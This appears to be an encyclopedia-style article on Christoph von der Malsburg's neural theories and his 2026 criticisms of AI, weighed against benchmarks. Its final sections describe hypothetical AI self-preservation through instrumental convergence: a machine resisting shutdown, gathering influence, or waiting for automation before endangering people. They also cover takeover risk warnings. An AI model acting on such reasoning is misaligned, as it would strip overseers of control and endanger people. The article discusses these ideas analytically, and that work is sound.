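The best system was the elastic bunch graph program from von der Malsburg's own group, by then about a decade old. On another set of 100 people, the 2008 model recognised 73 per cent of those wearing sunglasses or a scarf, against 96 per cent for a system published in 2005. The journal article described the model's results as in the same range as recent systems', but Wolfrum conceded in his thesis that they fell short of the best. He had not tuned the model, however, and its scores were still rising as he added picture points. Von der Malsburg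 has since acknowledged that this line of work is no longer state of the art in face recognition.

The 2008 model also gave synchrony a smaller role. In 1996 the timing of spikes had determined which connections grew during recognition. Now the open links alone represented which points belonged together, and von der Malsburg kept synchrony for the slower process of forming new connections. This weakens Shadlen and Movshon's objection that a neuron cannot pick out meaningful coincidences, since recognition no longer depends on them, although learning still does. The 2008 model did not grow its own links, but in 2015 Fernandes and von der Malsburg simulated how such circuits could organise themselves.

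### Net fragments

In *Concerning the Neuronal Code*, von der Malsburg (2018) extended the idea from faces to the whole mind. He proposed that the state of the brain at any moment consists of the active neurons and the active connections between them. On this view, the permanent wiring of the cortex is an overlay of net fragments, which are small groups of mutually supporting connections, and a thought is a combination of fragments that are active together.

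In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023), von der Malsburg defined the smallest fragment as one neuron together with the neurons that support it. A net is a larger set of active neurons in which each gets enough support from the others, perhaps through a few dozen active connections. Random wiring would hardly ever produce a net, because a neuron with 10,000 connections can expect only one active input if one neuron in 10,000 is active.

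So the connections must be in place beforehand, and in his theory Hebbian learning arranges them. Although a whole scene never repeats exactly, small patches of texture do. Neurons that respond to the same patch fire together repeatedly, and the connections among them grow into a fragment.

A new picture briefly excites far too many neurons, between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A wave of inhibition then silences those without enough support, leaving a net. Fragments combine by sharing neurons. No fragment can stay active on its own, so each survives only if overlapping fragments also fit the picture.

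Von der Malsburg illustrates this with a picture of a large face in which a seated person forms the nose. A detector limited to that spot would identify a person. A net that covers the whole face supports only the details that fit a face, so the viewer sees a nose.

The same short line can occur in a letter, a table edge or a mouth, so a single neuron for it would receive support from unrelated fragments. In the 2018 theory, each feature therefore has several interchangeable neurons with different connections to their neighbours. All of them respond at first, then the one with the most support from the rest of the picture silences the others. This changes the effective wiring within a fraction of a second without changing the strength of any synapse. The other way to switch connections is through control units, as in the face model. In support of these, von der Malsburg cites evidence that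 a patch of a neuron's receiving branches can have its own threshold, so that one synapse there can determine whether its neighbours have any effect.

### Joining neural networks and symbols

Classical AI represented thoughts as strings of symbols and processed them with rules, so it could easily distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". But programmers had to supply the rules, and Fodor and Pylyshyn, who defended the classical approach, did not explain where rules come from. Neural networks could learn, but had difficulty distinguishing the two sentences.

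Von der Malsburg thinks nets can do both. A net for "John loves Mary" would contain fragments for what the listener knows about John, Mary and loving, and fragments for the abstract pattern of subject, verb and object. Connections would tie John to the subject. The same parts could appear in nets for other sentences, and Hebbian learning would have formed them from experience.

He calls the abstract pattern a schema. Applying a schema means finding a one-to-one mapping that matches each element to one of the same type and keeps connected elements connected. The face model does this when it links the points of a picture to the landmarks of a stored face. He believes the same operation occurs when a listener parses a sentence or a lawyer applies a clause to a case.

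So far only the face version has worked in a simulation, and faces are a favourable case. The picture and the stored face are both flat sheets, so a good match at one point shows where to look for the neighbouring points. A sentence offers much less guidance of this kind. Von der Malsburg noted in 2018 that finding one network inside another is computationally intractable in general, and that efficient methods exist only for particular kinds of network. He has not shown that such methods exist for the networks behind sentences.

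Large language models have also weakened the case that AI needs this theory. In 2018 he compared AI to water behind a dam that would break once someone answered his questions about the neural code. By 2023 he acknowledged that machine learning systems were "evidently overcoming" the difficulties that Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised, and engineers had built them with little regard for neuroscience. His remaining objections were that these systems learned from masses of human-made data instead of from their surroundings, and that nobody could interpret their vast arrays of numbers as thoughts. Nets may still describe how the brain handles structure, but they are evidently not the only way to handle it.

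### The information in the genome

The theory requires a great deal of precise wiring. Von der Malsburg argues that the genes cannot list it, because the genome holds only a gigabyte of information and the list would take a petabyte. The human genome has 3.3 billion bases. Each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits, which gives 6.6 billion bits or about 0.8 gigabytes. He rounds this to one gigabyte.

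The cortex has about 10^14 synapses. To specify one of them, a list would have to name one of the brain's roughly 10^10 neurons as its partner, and that takes log₂(10^10), or about 33 bits. The total is

10^14 × 33 = 3.3 × 10^15 bits

Dividing by eight gives about 0.4 petabytes, which he rounds up to one petabyte. Without the rounding, the list is about 500,000 times larger than the genome. It makes little difference that most synapses connect nearby neurons. Even if each synapse could connect to only one of a million neighbours, specifying which one would take 20 bits instead of 33.

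Von der Malsburg thinks experience can't fill the gap either. He and his colleagues cite an estimate that people store only one or two bits per second in permanent memory, which comes to a few gigabits over a long life. They add that a virtual reality program of a few gigabytes could simulate what a small child sees.

Their solution, as in his 2021 retrospective, is a short generating procedure. A structure's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that can generate it. This length is small even for a Julia set, a fractal with endless detail. They conclude that if genes and experience supply only gigabytes of information, the brain's wiring must also come from a short procedure and must be highly regular. They propose network self-organization as that procedure because it explains retinotopy. The regularity would also help the brain learn from few examples, since the brain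 would start with structures suited to the natural world.

The calculation shows that the genes cannot contain a wiring list, but the wiring could still be irregular in its details, because chance can supply information too. Two brains could grow by the same rules, differ in billions of synapses and still have the same abilities, and a complete description of either would be enormous. The argument for self-organization as the procedure depends on the evidence about retinotopy, because other growth rules could be just as short.

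### A network trained on straight lines

The first program built on net fragments as such came after these papers. In *The Cooperative Network Architecture* (2024), Pascal Sager, Grewe, Jan Deriu, Stadelmann and von der Malsburg trained a network on pictures of straight lines.

Fixed filters first detect features in the picture. A second layer has several alternative neurons for each feature, and Hebbian learning sets the connections among them. The program adds up each neuron's support, scales it to between 0 and 1, and raises it to a power that starts at 1.2 and grows by 0.2 at each step. For example, if one neuron has a support of 0.9, another has 0.7, and both need 0.5 to fire, their values at the start are 0.88 and 0.65, so both fire. Four steps later the power is 2, the values are 0.81 and 0.49, and the second neuron stops firing. Its neighbours then lose its support, so isolated activity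 tends to die out while well-connected nets stay active.

The trained network could represent bent lines, digits and line drawings of objects, none of which were in its training data. Lines remained recognisable with noise levels of up to 59 per cent. The network reliably filled gaps of up to three pixels in a line, and sometimes gaps of six. Sager and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a conventional network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, on the same straight lines for comparison. The autoencoder failed on the new shapes and tolerated noise only up to about 11.5 per cent. It was slightly better at restoring missing pixels, but added noise elsewhere.

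The results with noise are better evidence for net fragments than the results with new drawings. Before any learning, the second layer copies the features that the filters detect, so it can already represent almost any drawing made of short lines. The learned fragments also let it tell a line from clutter. Sager and colleagues write that nets naturally solve the binding problem, but these experiments did not test whether the network could separate two overlapping objects.

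The network does not yet label or recognise anything, and Sager and colleagues leave photographs and object recognition to future work. The 2008 face model is still the part of the theory with scores on a standard task. There is also little evidence from the brain itself. In 2018 von der Malsburg hoped that maps of the cortex's connections would reveal an overlay of nets within a few years, but in 2023 he was still arguing from models and from general facts about the cortex, such as how many connections a neuron has.

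## Present role and public statements on AI

Von der Malsburg turned 84 in May 2026 and is still publishing. FIAS now gives his title as Fellow Emeritus, although the list of posts in his profile there still has him as a Senior Fellow. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) lists him in *People at the CAI* as visiting professor for neuroscience at its Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Winterthur. He gave the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich as an address on his 2023 paper, and his Rise of AI speaker profile lists it as a current affiliation.

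Much of his recent work comes out of Winterthur. From September 2023 to August 2025, the centre ran a fellowship project, funded by the canton of Zurich, that tried to combine von der Malsburg's ideas with deep learning by building net fragments into modern deep networks, according to ZHAW's *Machine Perception and Cognition Group*. The paper on the network trained on straight lines appeared in *Neural Computation* in March 2026 and made the cover of the issue, as Stadelmann notes in his list of publications. Sager and colleagues built their program on a convolutional network, a standard deep learning design for images. Von der Malsburg's public statements of 2026 are less conciliatory toward deep learning.

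### A new start from physics

In July 2026, von der Malsburg published an opinion piece for German physicists in which he called for a fresh start in AI, with physics playing a leading role. He granted that current AI can absorb the human knowledge on the internet and reproduce it in faultless language. But he argued that it depends entirely on people and cannot cope with natural environments without their help, whereas a squirrel understands its surroundings from birth.

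Deep learning adjusts the connections that run from input to output until the results agree with the training material. Von der Malsburg objects that nothing in this procedure makes the connections agree with one another, as his own theory of net fragments requires. He compares this requirement to the ban on contradictions in mathematics, which determines in advance which chains of reasoning are acceptable.

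Atoms join into molecules and molecules into solids, and the larger structure has properties that no single atom has. Von der Malsburg thinks the mind arises from neurons in a similar way. His example is a version of the Potts model, which physicists use to study how order spreads through a material. The model is a grid in which each site takes one of several states, called spins, and nearby sites influence each other's states.

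In his version, the grid represents the primary visual cortex, and each spin represents an image velocity at that point. Nearby sites support each other if their spins represent roughly the same velocity and oppose each other if the velocities clearly differ.

In an invented example, a ball rolls to the right in front of a wall. One site on the ball gets a poor signal from the retina, which favours "still" over "right" by 1 point. Of its eight neighbours, six signal "right" and two signal "still". Each neighbour adds 0.5 to the score of its own state and subtracts 0.5 from the other. "Right" then scores 6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 2, while "still" scores 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 0.5 = −1, so the site switches to "right". Sites on the wall have mostly "still" neighbours and stay "still". The ball therefore ends up as one patch of matching sites, which the rest of the brain can treat as a single object. Von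 der Malsburg writes that a system like this reproduces newborns' ability to pick out a moving object from its background.

He had given motion a similar role in Bochum. People tend to see short lines that lie end to end as one contour. In *Learning the Gestalt Rule of Collinearity from Object Motion*, Prodöhl, Würtz and von der Malsburg argued that the connections behind this tendency develop after birth, as the infant watches objects move, and they presented a network that learned the rule from such motion. Grouping by motion might therefore come first and teach the brain other ways of grouping that also work on stationary objects.

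The spin model is a small, clear solution to one part of the binding problem, since local rules alone produce a whole object. But it uses only one cue, so it would treat a horse and its rider as one object and would not separate a parked car from the street.

His contrast with deep learning is also too sharp for current language models, which use a network design called the transformer. In a step called self-attention, the transformer computes anew for each input how strongly each word should influence the others. These temporary links perform some of the functions that he assigned to fast-changing synapses in 1981.

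Von der Malsburg knows the transformer design well. In his slides for a talk in Winterthur, *Human Learning vs. ANN Learning* (2021), he went through self-attention and credited the new networks with "overcoming supervised learning" (learning from examples that people have labelled). He also observed that neural circuits can represent language. The talk's question, as announced in ZHAW's *How can kids learn so much faster than transformers?* (2021), is still a good one, and it is a much narrower complaint than the one he made in 2026.

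### Abstraction and human examples

He set out his criticism at greater length in an interview with hpd, a German secular news service. *Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen* ("Present-day AI is only a dangerous toy in human hands") appeared on 29 September 2026, a few days before he was due to speak at a symposium in Nuremberg.

Von der Malsburg finds that present AI lacks, first, abstraction, which he defines as the ability to relate the endless variety of sensory input to a few general schemas without help. A child does this when it recognizes its grandmother in its own stick drawing. He thinks the brain does it by finding the same kinds of details in the same arrangement, as his face recognition programs did. Present AI, he says, starts from unstructured collections of features and lacks a workable account of how neurons represent a whole object,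 such as the glass in front of him.

He blames this weakness for AI's dependence on human examples, which he had already criticised in 2023. The AI boom began in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published a network that had learned to recognise objects from photographs labelled by people. Language models start from text, in which people have already done the abstracting. He adds that these models cannot make contact with the natural world by themselves or apply abstract principles, including ethical ones.

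The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet devised, bear directly on the first part of this. They give an AI system visual puzzles it has never seen, and it has to find the rule behind each one. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of that year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner.

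ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. The best models scored under 1 per cent at launch. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent in November with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard setup.

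An adapted setup need not give away any answers, even if a gap of 30 points between two setups looks suspicious. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when the company let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its previous reasoning and condense long histories. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The settings helped it remember what it had tried, but it still had to work out the game.

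These results refute the broad form of von der Malsburg's claim. A system that discovers an unstated rule in an unfamiliar game is abstracting without anyone having labelled the rule for it. He could fairly answer that the games are clean, flat and visually simple, so playing them involves little of the step from raw sensation to objects. He could also point out that Faisal credits the competition's progress partly to symbolic reasoning, which von der Malsburg also wants to combine with neural networks.

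His July description of AI as something that absorbs and reproduces human knowledge has also held up badly. By then or shortly afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, for which there was no human proof to reproduce. This long-standing conjecture says that if a network stays in one piece when any single link is cut, one can always choose a set of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them.

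### Perception, robots and cars

His case is stronger on perception. *HumanSightBench*, a test published in November 2026, reports consistent weaknesses in current models. Its 2,876 short questions about pictures were chosen because people find them easy, and they range from reading text to counting and following objects.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classifies 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on 522 tasks by type of error. In 53 per cent, the model misjudged something plainly visible, such as an object's size, orientation or alignment with other things. Another 41 per cent involved something the viewer has to infer, such as an earlier event or a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. Faulty logic accounted for only 5 per cent.

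Several of these visible properties are spatial relations, which von der Malsburg would expect the models to struggle with. He told hpd that a proper representation of a glass must include all its details and their positions relative to one another. The models also tended to fail in the same way. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. This suggests a weakness in the general approach rather than one company's mistake, though similar training data alone might explain the shared failures. The percentages describe only the failures and do not show that a network of the present kind could never learn these things.

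An older test comes closest to his spin model. *Time Blindness* (2025) used videos whose content is visible only through change over time. People identified 98 per cent of the patterns and the video models none. *Time Blindness* attributes the failure to the way these models process the content of each frame before connecting the frames. A grid of spins that groups points by their common motion would be a natural way to approach this problem. But the models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

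Von der Malsburg uses robots and cars as practical examples. He says that people must train humanoid robots by demonstrating billions of movements, and he fears that usable household robots are a very long way off. He adds that driverless cars still cannot handle every situation after decades of work and billions of kilometres of driving.

Von der Malsburg is right that self-driving cars can't handle every situation, but human drivers can't either, and driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several cities. He overstates how much robots need demonstrations, since many learn to walk largely by trial and error in simulation. Handling household objects is harder, and developers still rely heavily on people to show robots how to do it. His caution may come partly from his own experience with face recognition products.

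He wants a change of paradigm, and suspects that the present technology may have to reach a crisis first. The crisis could be financial, if AI earns too little to cover the investment, or regulatory, if nobody can control its behaviour. Either might weaken the dominance of deep learning, but neither would specifically favour his own approach. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science whose idea of a paradigm he uses, held that scientists give one up only when they have another to adopt, and net fragments have so far handled only line drawings.

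### Goals and limits

Von der Malsburg told hpd that AI's lack of stable goals is a worse problem than its trouble with the natural world. He defines intelligence as the successful pursuit of goals in changing circumstances. Squirrels and pigeons inherit their goals, and their brains work out what those goals require in each new situation. An AI built on this model would be "born" with a few very simple goals. It would mature by playing in the physical world and following examples, and in the process become part of human society.

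Von der Malsburg opposes giving machines a will of their own. He says that as long as people are in control, they should choose AI's goals themselves and keep its actions within narrow limits. He considers it quite unnecessary to give an AI a drive for self-preservation, a claim to power or an equivalent of human dignity. Dogs and horses, he says, have drives that confine them to their role, and are content with it if their owners keep them properly. He wants people to shape their "artificial servants" in the same way.

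Self-preservation can arise without anyone putting it in. Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep a warehouse stocked. The shelves will go empty if someone switches it off, so a machine that plans well has a reason to prevent this and to acquire money and influence that might help later. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. Leaving out a survival drive removes one source of the danger, but planning can still produce it. Dogs and horses are an odd comparison, since both have a strong drive to stay alive and are manageable mainly because people can outthink them.

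He would presumably answer that the narrow limits rule out such plans. He wants to impose these limits with the same mechanism that maps an abstract goal onto a concrete situation, but that mechanism has so far worked only for faces. A rule such as "do not resist being switched off" would have to apply to situations that look nothing like one another, and he has not shown how a network could match the rule to such situations. His advice to limit AI narrowly makes sense for present systems too, but they would need another way to enforce the limits.

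### The extinction warning

When he gave the interview, Germany was debating whether AI could wipe out humanity. On 16 September, Stoppel (2026) reported in *Wie könnte eine Super-KI die Menschheit auslöschen?* that an employee's departure from the AI company Anthropic had fuelled the argument about AI's dangers, and that some insiders considered extinction within a few years a real risk.

When hpd asked about such scenarios, von der Malsburg discussed a statement by Jacob Coxon. He summarised Coxon as saying that AI had already matched human intelligence and that there was a non-negligible chance it could wipe out humanity within a decade. Von der Malsburg said the two claims were logically inconsistent and was astonished that nobody had noticed. He argued that a fully intelligent AI would surely recognise that its existence depends on a working world economry run by people, so it would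 not destroy them on purpose and would probably be clever enough not to do so by accident.

The argument has some force for the present. Data centres need power stations, spare parts and chip factories, and all of these need people, so an AI that killed those people this year would soon stop running.

But Coxon's claim, as von der Malsburg reports it, covers a decade. If machines learn to run the power stations and factories in that time, AI would no longer depend on people, and an AI that understood its position would have a reason to wait and to help with the automation. So the two claims are compatible. Von der Malsburg's argument must also assume that people will remain indispensable, which rests on his forecast that capable robots are a long way off. It also assumes that the AI wants to go on existing. An AI that cared only about some task might accept its own end if the task was finished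 by then.

Others who know the technology well take the opposite view. In November the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary, described in Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* (2026), in which leading computer scientists discussed AI's dangers, including the possible end of civilisation. The same month Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton, whose 2012 work von der Malsburg credits with starting the boom, said at the same event that people do not know how to keep a superintelligence under control.
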